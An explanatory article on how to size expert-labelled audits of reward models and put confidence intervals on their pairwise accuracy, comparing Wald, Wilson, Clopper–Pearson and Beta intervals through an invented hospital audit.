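# Sample sizes and confidence intervals for pairwise reward-model accuracy

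## What pairwise accuracy measures and what a sample of expert labels can show

A reward model is a model that scores responses to a prompt, or picks the better of two, in place of human judgment when developers train or evaluate a language model. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that scored well. People don't read most of these responses. If the reward model scores fluent wrong answers above clumsy right ones, training pushes the language model towards fluent wrong answers.

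Developers build most reward models from comparisons. A person sees a prompt with two candidate responses (a pair, from here on) and marks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, a fitting procedure looks for a scoring function that makes the recorded choices probable. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(\text{response 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

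Under this formula, a response that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time, one that scores two points higher should win about 88% of the time, and two responses with equal scores have an even chance. A single score, such as 4.1, has no meaning except relative to other scores, so the natural test of a finished reward model is another comparison.

The people who mark the better response are often not experts in its subject. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) observe in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* that most reward models learn from general-purpose preference data, which favour helpfulness, fluency and conversational quality. Crowds also supply much of the test data. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built the reward-model benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* using 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena,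 a public website where users vote between two anonymous responses. They deliberately avoided expert annotators so that the labels would reflect ordinary use. That choice is sensible for learning which of two holiday plans people prefer, but poor for questions about drug interactions or limitation periods, where a layperson may not notice a mistake. For such questions, somebody has to audit the reward model by checking it against the verdicts of domain experts.

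### Counting agreements, and what to do with ties

An expert label is one domain expert's verdict on which response in a pair is better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the reward model prefers the response the expert prefers. Franzone and colleagues write it in the standard form, with $r_i^+$ for the preferred and $r_i^-$ for the rejected response to prompt $i$, and $s$ for the reward model's score:

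$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[s(r_i^+) > s(r_i^-)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The error rate is one minus the accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, so the useful range runs from 50% to 100%. Some benchmarks report accuracy on a different task. *RewardBench 2* (2025) requires the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. Guessing gives 25% on that task, so its scores are not directly comparable with pairwise accuracy.

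Either the expert or the reward model can rate two responses as equal, and the reported accuracy depends on how these ties are counted. Suppose an expert judges 100 pairs and calls 20 of them equally good, and the reward model agrees with the expert on 64 of the other 80. Its accuracy is 80% if ties are dropped, 74% if each tie gets half credit, and 64% if every tie counts as a miss. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on metrics for machine translation, proposes giving a metric credit when it correctly predicts a tie. Under that rule, a reward model that hardly ever gives two responses the same score would stay near 64%. The problem remains when experts have no tie option. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that people who must choose between equally good responses choose at random. Under that assumption, the expected accuracy in this example is again 74%, because the reward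 model would match half of the 20 random choices on average.

Researchers commonly drop ties, as Frick and colleagues do. Franzone and colleagues do too, which reduces their 3,600 comparisons to 1,220 pairs, about a third. The resulting accuracy covers only pairs with a clear winner, which are the easier ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) provides some evidence from a related problem, comparing two language models by votes on Chatbot Arena. The median tie rate was 21.1% when the models were nearly level, and across well-sampled matchups tie rates fell as the margin grew (a correlation of −0.575). The paper concludes that discarding ties gives a best-case estimate. If an auditor fixes the rule for ties before labelling starts and reports how many there were, readers can at least recalculate the accuracy.

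Ties in the reward model's own scores also need a rule. Reward models that grade each response on a short rubric scale produce them regularly. The model in *IRPM* (2026) gave both responses the same score on 8.2% of pairs on average. *IRPM* gives each tie half credit, the expected result of breaking ties at random, and reduces the number of ties by averaging eight scores per response. The strict inequality in the formula above counts every tie as an error. At a tie rate of 8.2%, the two rules differ by about four points of accuracy, as much as many claimed improvements.

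### Why the labels must be new, and why there are few of them

A flexible model can fit the choices it was trained on without learning anything that generalizes to new pairs, so an audit needs labels held out from training. Labels used to choose among several versions of the reward model are also unsuitable, because the chosen version's accuracy on those pairs is partly due to luck.

Accuracy against held-out experts is often modest. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a reward model trained on pairs that the same scientist had rated for novelty, feasibility and probability. On held-out pairs, the biology version reached 69% for novelty and 62% for feasibility. The paper's reward models still exceeded the rate at which one conference reviewer agrees with another's preference between two submissions, which the researchers used as a benchmark. No reward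 model can reach 100% where experts disagree among themselves.

Expert time is expensive. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts labelled through extensive work by law students and review by experienced attorneys. It cost an estimated total of about $2 million, or close to $4,000 a contract. Bowyer and colleagues also note that specialised test sets often hold only tens to hundreds of items per task. Human-labelled test sets for reward models are about as small, even when they don't need scarce specialists. *DualEval* (2026) scored two reward models on 120 to 376 human-labelled pairs per subject area. Franzone and colleagues used an AI judge, so labelling cost them little, but they started from 100 expert-written legal questions and ended with a test set of 156 pairs.

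### An invented audit

In this invented example, a hospital group wants to choose between two reward models, A and B, for medical advice. Physicians label 300 pairs, three from each of 100 prompts, and there are no ties.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 195 | 39 | 234 |
| A wrong | 21 | 45 | 66 |
| Total | 216 | 84 | 300 |

Reward model A matches the physicians on 234 of 300 pairs (78%), and reward model B matches them on 216 (72%). The two models disagree on 60 pairs, of which A is right on 39 and B on 21. On the 45 pairs where both are wrong, both choose the response the physician rejected.

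These 300 pairs matter to the hospital only for what they show about all the pairs that the chosen reward model might have to judge in use. The 300 pairs are the sample, and all the pairs the model might have to judge are the population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the corresponding population of test questions a super-population, which is hypothetical, infinite and unseen. The model has a true accuracy on its population of pairs, but no audit observes it directly.

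If the hospital repeated the exercise with 100 new prompts, A might score 75% or 80% without any change in A. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples of the same design. For A, it is about 2.4 points if the 300 pairs are independent. The three pairs from each prompt probably are not independent, which tends to make the true standard error larger. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many labels.

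A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. In large samples, it extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from roughly 73% to 83%. The 95% is a property of the method, not the probability that the true value lies between these two particular numbers, although people often read it that way. Coverage is the share of a method's intervals that contain the true value. If a method for 95% intervals has only 88% coverage, its intervals are too narrow.

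A hypothesis test starts from a claim that the evaluator would like to rule out, called the null hypothesis, such as "A and B are equally accurate". The evaluator calculates how often data at least as lopsided as the observed data would occur if the null hypothesis were true. If that probability is below a threshold chosen beforehand, usually 5%, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result statistically significant. Bowyer and colleagues explain that a standard two-sided test at the 5% level rejects a value exactly when the matching 95% confidence interval excludes it. The test and the interval therefore share their assumptions, so when a small sample makes one unreliable, the other is unreliable too.

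Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give the example of two dialogue systems where 65% of people prefer the second. A survey of 100 people would give a significant result more than 80% of the time, while a survey of 25 would do so only about 30% of the time.

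The small survey can also exaggerate the second system's lead. With 25 people, the second system needs at least 18 votes, or 72%, for its lead to be significant at the 5% level in a binomial test. Every survey of this size that finds a significant lead for the second system therefore overstates its true share of 65%. With 100 people, 61 votes are enough, which is below the true share. The size of a significant difference from a small audit is somewhat suspect, even when its direction is right.

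### Three claims that need different evidence

An audit can support the claim that a single reward model's error rate is below a limit. The null hypothesis is that the error rate is at or above the limit, so the auditor needs an interval whose upper end falls below it. A's observed error rate is 22%, but on the rough interval above, the true rate could be as high as 27%. If the hospital's limit is 25%, the audit has not established the claim, even though the observed rate is below the limit. It would establish the claim if the limit were 30%.

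Superiority is the claim that one reward model is more accurate than another. The null hypothesis is that they are equally accurate, and the evidence for superiority is a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy that lies entirely on one side of zero. A leads B by 6 percentage points on the same 300 pairs. Whether that lead is larger than chance would produce depends mainly on the 60 pairs where the two models disagree, and the separate intervals for A and B are not enough to determine this.

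Often the practical question is instead whether B is close enough to A. For example, the hospital might accept a slightly worse B because B runs on its own machines and A does not. It would then need evidence of non-inferiority, which means that B is not worse than A by more than a margin, say 3 points. The null hypothesis is that B is worse by 3 points or more, and to reject it the auditor must show that the whole confidence interval for B's accuracy minus A's is above −3 points. The hospital has to base the margin on the harm a wrong verdict would do to it, and set it before seeing the labels, because almost any result can pass a margin chosen afterwards.

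To support non-inferiority, the confidence interval for the difference must rule out a deficit larger than the chosen margin. People often infer equivalence from a non-significant difference instead. But an audit with 20 labels will almost never find a significant difference between two decent reward models, so by that reasoning the least informative audits would provide the best evidence of equivalence. At a margin of 3 points, an interval of −2 to +4 points supports non-inferiority and one of −15 to +17 does not, though both include zero.

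### What the 300 pairs stand for

So far the sample has stood for a population of future pairs, but somebody might want to know only how A does on these 300 pairs, for instance because they are the acceptance test in a contract. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two cases. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of test items, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in the set.

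Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can share one estimate and still need different intervals. Benchmark accuracy concerns only the items in the benchmark, so the choice of items adds no uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in the model under test, which may answer the same question differently on a second run. Many reward models return the same score for the same response every time. If A is one of them, and we take the physicians' verdicts as given, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 78% and needs no interval. As an estimate of A's generalized accuracy, the 78% has a standard error of 2.4 points or more.

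NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, shows the effect for language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual standard error formula, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of language models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. The report also uses generalized linear mixed models, regression models that here estimate a difficulty for each question. These give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require further assumptions. NIST lets evaluators choose the target and asks them to state it. For an audit that informs a decision about future use, the target is nearly always generalized accuracy.

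### Drawing pairs so that the claim holds

A confidence interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the pairs were drawn at random from the population, and no formula can check this afterwards. If the hospital's 100 prompts came from a medical licensing exam, the interval describes the reward model's accuracy only on exam questions.

Random sampling is uncommon in language-model benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduce such benchmarks and found that 17.1% sampled at least some of their items at random, and 7.0% sampled all of them at random. Another 12.3% used only data that was readily available.

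An audit should draw its prompts at random from the intended use, ideally from logs of real requests. Frick and colleagues come fairly close for general chat. They drew 50,000 Chatbot Arena contests at random, removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and then took a subsample. They also weighted the draw so that the 20 language models behind the responses appeared equally often, which tests the models evenly but doesn't match the mix any particular user would meet. The mix of prompts matters too, because accuracy varies by subject. One reward model in *DualEval* agreed with people on 87.5% of mathematics pairs and 71.5% of miscellaneous ones, so its overall accuracy depends on the share of mathematics pairs in the test.

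The responses should come from the language models whose outputs the reward model will score. Benchmark builders sometimes make the rejected response by damaging a good one, but Frick and colleagues object that such errors differ from those a reward model encounters in training. Their results also show that a shortcut such as length could earn a high score. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which as its name suggests judges by length, matched the correct answer on only 31% of their programming pairs. With its preferences reversed, it would score about 69%, level with some of the best reward models in the table, without reading any code. Franzone and colleagues avoided artificial errors by having four language models of very different sizes answer each legal question and using the mistakes they made. Even a realistic set goes out of date, since RLHF changes the language model and therefore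 the responses that need scoring.

Experts should not know which language model wrote a response or which response the reward model preferred, because seeing its preference could sway them to agree. The order on the screen should be random so that a habit of favouring the left-hand response does not bias the labels. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small human check of this kind, in which three annotators compared 150 anonymized pairs in randomized order. The annotators were non-experts recruited internally by the research team, so the procedure is a better model for an audit than the labels are. Letting experts skip awkward pairs would also introduce bias, since the reward model is likely to get those pairs wrong.

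### What happens when somebody keeps only the hard pairs

Evaluators have good reason to filter for difficulty. Expert labels are scarce, and labels on easy pairs reveal little because all reward models agree with the expert there. In *RewardBench* (2024), one reward model scored 98.3% on ordinary chat pairs and 65.8% on hard ones, while another scored 97.8% and 50.7%. The gap between them was half a point on ordinary chat and about 15 points on hard chat, where the second model did no better than guessing.

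Neither set alone predicts accuracy in use. If 80% of pairs in deployment resembled the ordinary set and 20% the hard one, the first reward model would be right on about 91.8% of pairs and the second on about 88.4%, a gap of 3.4 points. In an audit using only hard pairs, the first model's error rate would be 34% instead of about 8%, and the gap between the models would be 15 points.

The invented audit offers an extreme example of this. If the physicians had labelled only the 60 pairs on which A and B disagree, A would have scored 65% and B 35%. Those figures are correct for the 60 pairs but useless as estimates of accuracy on all pairs. Someone who knows that disagreements make up a fifth of all pairs can still recover A's overall lead, which is a fifth of 30 points, or 6 points. In general, an evaluator can correct for a filter by recording how likely each pair was to enter the sample and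 weighting the results accordingly. Published benchmarks seldom allow this. For the part of their benchmark with checkable answers, Frick and colleagues discard, with a few exceptions, prompts on which a language model gets fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its responses right, so the accuracy they report applies only to the remaining prompts.

Filtering may also change which reward model looks best. Frick and colleagues found that, among top reward models, *RewardBench* scores correlated negatively with the quality of the language models produced by RLHF. This is suggestive at most, because they were presenting a rival benchmark and the two benchmarks differ in many ways besides difficulty. It is still a reason to prefer a simple random sample when estimating how a reward model will do in a particular use.

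### The calls for error bars

These statistical methods are not new, and researchers have been asking their colleagues to use them for years. In 2020, Card and colleagues examined comparisons in natural-language processing and concluded that underpowered experiments were common. For WNLI, a widely used test set with 147 items, they estimated that a new system would need to beat the best existing one by 5.3 points to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The papers that claimed progress on WNLI reported an average gain of 1.7 points.

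Miller, writing at the AI company Anthropic in 2024, criticised a "highest number is best" mentality and asked researchers to report a standard error with every score. A few months later, Bowyer and colleagues agreed with the aim but objected that the large-sample formulas Miller recommends give intervals that are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, as most expert audits do. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the government agency NIST, opened a draft guide, AI 800-2, to public comment on 30 January 2026. The draft includes a section on analysing and reporting results. AI 800-3 came out the next month. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, says in its abstract that the tools already exist but adoption is uneven.

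Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, repeats the common claim that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers conducted any statistical tests. The figure comes from Bean and colleagues, whose 29 reviewers coded benchmark papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". A paper with error bars and no test would qualify, so the share that ran a test may be lower. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately across the questionnaire, so the figure is approximate. It also covers language-model benchmarks in general, of which tests of reward models are a small part.

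Published error bars may cover a narrower range than readers assume. Arawjo finds that AI companies mostly plot one standard error on either side of the score, a range that captures the true value only about 68% of the time. In the invented audit, such bars would run from 75.6% to 80.4% for A and from 69.4% to 74.6% for B, and would not overlap. The 95% intervals for the same scores overlap by almost four points. Checking for overlap is not the right test with either kind of bar, because the two reward models judged the same pairs.

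## Putting an interval on one reward model's error rate

Reward model A matched the physicians on 234 of 300 pairs, so its observed error rate is 22%. The width of the confidence interval around that rate depends on the number of labels, the accuracy itself and, in a small audit, the formula used. The standard formulas all assume independent pairs, so we treat A's 300 pairs as independent for now. A design effect (the factor by which shared prompts multiply the variance) will later widen A's intervals.

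### The usual formula and where it breaks

The number of correct verdicts in $n$ independent pairs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. If the observed accuracy is $\hat{p}$, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For A, the standard error (SE) is $\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.22 / 300}$, or 2.4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is $\hat{p} \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. This gives 73.3% to 82.7% for A's accuracy, and so 17.3% to 26.7% for its error rate. Miller recommends the Wald interval because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results is approximately normal even when each result is only a zero or a one.

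The approximation is poor when errors are few. Suppose the hospital also has 20 labelled pairs in cardiology, and a reward model gets 19 of them right. The Wald interval for its accuracy runs from 85.4% to 104.6%. If the model gets all 20 right, $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, as if 20 labels were enough to show that the model never errs.

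Bowyer and colleagues show that an interval overshoots when the observed error rate is above zero but below $1/(1 + n/1.96^2)$. In any audit of 14 or more labels, the interval therefore runs past 100% when there are one, two or three errors. A larger audit avoids this only if it finds at least four errors. In practice, Bowyer and colleagues found both overshooting and zero-width intervals for language models on a 20-question test of tool use and on the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition.

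Cutting the interval off at 100% removes the impossible values but does not fix its coverage. The formula estimates the standard error from the same labels as the accuracy, so a lucky sample makes the accuracy estimate too high and the interval too narrow. A reward model with a true error rate of 5% makes no errors on 20 pairs 36% of the time. The interval then shrinks to the single point 100% and misses the true accuracy of 95%, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true accuracy at most 64% of the time.

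Two common substitutes do not help much. Replacing 1.96 with the slightly larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution still gives an interval of zero width when the standard error is zero. The bootstrap draws many new samples of the same size from the observed labels, with replacement, and uses the spread of their accuracies as the interval. If the observed labels contain no errors, neither does any resample, so the bootstrap interval is also a single point.

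### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval changes which standard error goes into the calculation. For each candidate value $p$ of the true accuracy, it uses the standard error that the estimate would have if $p$ were correct. It then keeps every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed accuracy:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

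Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

The interval's centre is the accuracy the audit would have found with about four extra labels, half of them correct. For A, this moves the centre from 78.0% to 77.6%, and the interval runs from 73.0% to 82.3%. With 20 labels, the four extra labels pull the centre well below the observed accuracy, so the interval cannot pass 100%. The extra term under the square root prevents the interval from shrinking to a point.

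Clopper–Pearson intervals avoid the normal approximation altogether. The lower end is the accuracy at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of exactly 2.5%, and the upper end is the accuracy at which a result at least as bad would have that probability. For A the lower end solves

$$\sum_{k=234}^{300} \binom{300}{k} p^k (1-p)^{300-k} = 0.025$$

which gives 72.9%, and the matching equation for the other end gives 82.6%. If every verdict is correct, the upper end is 100%. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95% at every sample size and every true accuracy, which the Wilson interval does not. The price is width. Counts of errors are whole numbers, so no rule based on them can hit 95% exactly at every accuracy, and a method that may never fall below 95% has to sit above it most of the time.

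The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each accuracy was before the audit. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After $S$ correct verdicts out of $n$, Bayes' rule turns this prior into a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + S$ and $1 + n - S$. For A, the parameters are 235 and 67, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 73.0% to 82.3%.

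Unlike a confidence interval, a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true accuracy with 95% probability, given the prior. The same posterior distribution also gives other probabilities, such as the roughly 88% probability that A's error rate is below 25%. But the uniform prior treats an accuracy of 5% as being as plausible as one of 80%, which nobody believes about a reward model. Bowyer and colleagues prefer it because it lets the labels determine the result. A more realistic prior would give narrower intervals, but anyone who disliked the result could dispute the prior.

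The four methods give these 95% intervals for A and for the two cardiology results:

| Method | 234 of 300 correct | 19 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 73.3% to 82.7% | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 73.0% to 82.3% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 72.9% to 82.6% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 73.0% to 82.3% | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

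The choice of method moves each end of A's interval by less than half a percentage point, but it moves the lower end by about ten points for the reward model with 19 of 20 correct. After a perfect score, the Beta interval excludes 100%, the accuracy the audit observed, because it cuts 2.5% from each end of the distribution. An auditor could instead cut 5% from the lower end only, which gives an interval of 86.7% to 100%.

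None of these methods needs special software. SciPy, a standard Python library, computes the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals with its `binomtest` function and Beta distribution quantiles with `beta`.

### Which intervals kept their coverage

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions), or 80,000 in all. They then computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, counted how many contained the true accuracy, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

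The Wald and bootstrap intervals had lower coverage than stated, and the shortfall was largest in the smallest datasets. With 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage for the Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to the stated level at all four dataset sizes. Clopper–Pearson coverage never fell below the stated level, but the intervals were wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Beta interval instead.

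The Beta interval did well partly because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same distribution as the prior, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore reran the simulation with other distributions, including one centred on about 83%, a more plausible accuracy for a reward model. The Beta intervals were then too wide in small datasets, which is safer than being too narrow, and the excess width shrank as the datasets grew. The results were much the same when the researchers fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 datasets for each.

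An average over all accuracies conceals how much the damage depends on the accuracy itself. For a fixed true accuracy, one can calculate coverage exactly by adding up the binomial probabilities of every result whose interval contains the truth:

| True accuracy | Labels | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 92.1% | 95.6% | 97.8% |
| 80% | 100 | 93.3% | 94.1% | 96.7% |
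| 80% | 300 | 94.7% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| 95% | 20 | 63.9% | 92.5% | 98.4% |
| 95% | 100 | 87.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 95% | 300 | 92.6% | 95.5% | 96.7% |

At 80% accuracy, the Wald interval's coverage falls at most a few points below its stated level. At 95% accuracy, its coverage is far too low with 20 labels, noticeably low with 100, and still low with 300. Reward models rarely reach 95% on difficult expert questions, but some exceed it on easy material, such as the ordinary chat pairs in *RewardBench*. The Wilson interval's coverage also dips below its stated level at some accuracies and sample sizes, because its guarantee is only approximate.

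Arawjo (2026) more recently found the same ranking in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which simulated 12 accuracies from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of accuracy and size. Averaged over the 12 accuracies, the Wald interval covered the truth 69.1% of the time with 15 labels and 91.3% with 100. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed between 94.6% and 96.0% at every size reported. Seven of the 12 accuracies are at most 10% or at least 90%, which lowers the Wald interval's average coverage. When Arawjo instead drew small samples from real language-model benchmarks and treated the full-benchmark score as the truth, Wald coverage was 84.9% with 15 items and 94.9% with 100.

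Arawjo also reports each method's lowest coverage across the simulated combinations, which was 16.6% for the Wald interval, 81.0% for the Beta interval with a uniform prior, 90.8% for Wilson and 95.0% for Clopper–Pearson. A small example gives a similar figure for the Beta interval. If the true error rate is 2% and there are ten labels, a single error puts the lower end of the interval at 2.3%. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when there are no errors, which happens 82% of the time. Clopper–Pearson's coverage never dropped this low, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average. Arawjo recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong scores and strongly advises against the bootstrap for samples below 100.

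### How far the advice really differs

Miller argues that the central limit theorem applies to any test with "a large number of questions", which makes the bootstrap an unnecessary complication. He does not say how large the number must be, but his worked example includes HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Bowyer and colleagues also accept the Wald interval for tests with thousands of questions, so the two recommendations conflict mainly for audits with up to a few hundred labels.

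For many audits in that range, the conflict has little effect on the numbers. Miller's invented model scores 83.6% on HumanEval. The Wald interval runs from 77.9% to 89.3% and the Wilson interval from 77.2% to 88.5%, a difference too small to change any sensible decision. Miller also suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, a figure he bases on what is needed to compare two models. With 1,000 labels and an accuracy of 80%, the endpoints of the two intervals differ by about a tenth of a percentage point.

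Bowyer and colleagues don't give a sample size at which the Wald interval becomes safe, because it depends on the context and is hard to know beforehand. The exact coverages above support this, since 100 labels are nearly enough at 80% accuracy but 300 are not quite enough at 95%. Their stronger argument is that nobody needs to know the size, because the Wilson interval takes one line of code and is no worse in large samples. Wilson is therefore the better default for an expert audit.

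A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. If a reward model gets three out of three pairs right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 44% to 100%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Arawjo's software, *evalstats*, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 labels.

### Labels needed for an interval of a given width

To plan an audit, an evaluator can turn the standard error formula round. If the interval should extend $h$ either side of the estimate and the expected accuracy is $p$, the number of labels is

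$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

| Expected accuracy | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 896 |
| 80% | 61 | 246 | 683 |
| 90% | 35 | 138 | 384 |

The formula comes from the Wald interval, but the choice of interval makes little difference for planning. With 61 labels and an observed accuracy of 80%, the Wilson interval extends 9.9 percentage points on either side of its centre.

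The evaluator has to guess the accuracy before seeing any labels. A guess closer to 50% is more cautious because the number of labels needed is greatest at 50%, at 96 for ±10 points, 384 for ±5 and 1,067 for ±3. But a wrong guess does little harm. An evaluator who expects 80% accuracy and collects 246 labels gets an interval of ±5.7 points instead of ±5 if the accuracy turns out to be 70%.

Narrow intervals soon require an impractical number of labels. At 80% accuracy, narrowing the interval from ±10 points to ±5 takes about 185 more labels, and narrowing it from ±5 to ±3 takes another 437. An interval of ±1 point would take more than 6,000 in total. More labels may not be worth collecting if no decision depends on the extra precision. For example, a hospital that would reject every reward model below 70% accuracy can learn enough about one with a true accuracy of 90% from a few dozen labels.

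### Certifying that the error rate is below a limit

Many audits only need to show that the error rate is not too high. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end. An auditor who needs only an upper bound can put the whole 5% at that end, which lowers the bound somewhat. For A's 66 errors in 300, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 27.1%, and the one-sided upper bound is 26.3%, still above the hospital's limit of 25%. If A's true error rate were exactly 25%, it would make 66 or fewer errors in 300 about 13% of the time, well above the 5% that the auditor can accept.

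The simplest case is an audit that finds no errors. A reward model with error rate $e$ gets $n$ independent pairs right with probability $(1-e)^n$. The upper bound is the error rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln(1-e)$ is close to $-e$ when $e$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. This is the rule of three: no errors in 300 pairs means an error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. It slightly overstates the bound in small samples. After 20 pairs without an error the rule gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%. (The interval for 20 out of 20 in the earlier table allows for an error rate of 16.8%, because it is two-sided.)

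To certify an error rate below 10% with no errors, the auditor needs $0.9^n \le 0.05$. The smallest such $n$ is 29. If the plan allows one error, the probability of zero or one error at an error rate of 10% must be no more than 5%:

$$0.9^n + n \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

With 45 labels the left side is 5.2%, and with 46 it is 4.8%, so the plan needs 46. The same calculation gives the other entries:

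| Errors allowed | Labels to certify below 10% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | Labels to certify below 5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 59 | 22% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 93 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 124 | 40% |

These plans use the Clopper–Pearson bound because it guarantees the stated limit on the chance of approving a bad model, which justifies the few extra labels it needs. Wilson is the better default for describing an accuracy, but an auditor using a one-sided Wilson bound would certify an error rate below 10% after only 25 pairs without an error. A reward model with an error rate of exactly 10% gets all 25 pairs right 7.2% of the time, so the auditor would be running a larger risk than the stated 5%.

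Low limits also require very reliable experts, since their mistakes put a floor under the error rate that an audit can measure.

### Planning an audit that a good reward model will pass

A plan with only 29 labels protects against approving a bad reward model, but it does very little to protect a good one from failing. A reward model with a true error rate of 5%, half the limit, gets 29 pairs in a row right with probability $0.95^{29}$, or about 23%, so it fails more than three times out of four. Failing also doesn't show that the model is bad. One error in 29 pairs gives an observed error rate of 3.4% with an upper bound of 15.3%, so the true rate could be above or below the limit.

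Plans that allow more errors need more labels and give a good reward model a better chance. To choose one, the auditor specifies the limit $L$, a true error rate $e$ at which the model deserves to pass, and the desired chance of passing. For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model at the limit and an 80% chance of passing at $e$, the normal approximation gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{L(1-L)} + 0.842\sqrt{e(1-e)}}{L - e}\right)^2$$

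The constant 1.645 cuts off the top 5% of a normal distribution, and 0.842 cuts off the top 20%. With a limit of 10% and a true rate of 5%, the result is 183 labels.

The exact binomial calculation gives nearly the same answer. The smallest plan that works has 179 labels and allows 11 errors. A reward model at the 10% limit would pass 4.9% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 5% would pass 81% of the time. This plan needs about six times as many labels as the zero-error plan, and the extra labels make a good model more likely to pass.

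Adding labels can lower the good model's chance of passing, because the number of allowed errors rises in whole steps. A plan with 190 labels can allow only 11 errors, which drops that chance to 76%. With 191 labels, the plan can allow 12 errors, and the chance rises to 84%. An auditor should choose a sample size at the start of a step and check the plan with an exact calculation, instead of rounding up the formula's answer to a convenient number.

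How far the true error rate is below the limit matters far more than these steps. If the true rate is 2%, the 61-label plan gives an 88% chance of certifying that it is below 10%, but if the true rate is 8%, even an 80% chance takes about 1,300 labels.

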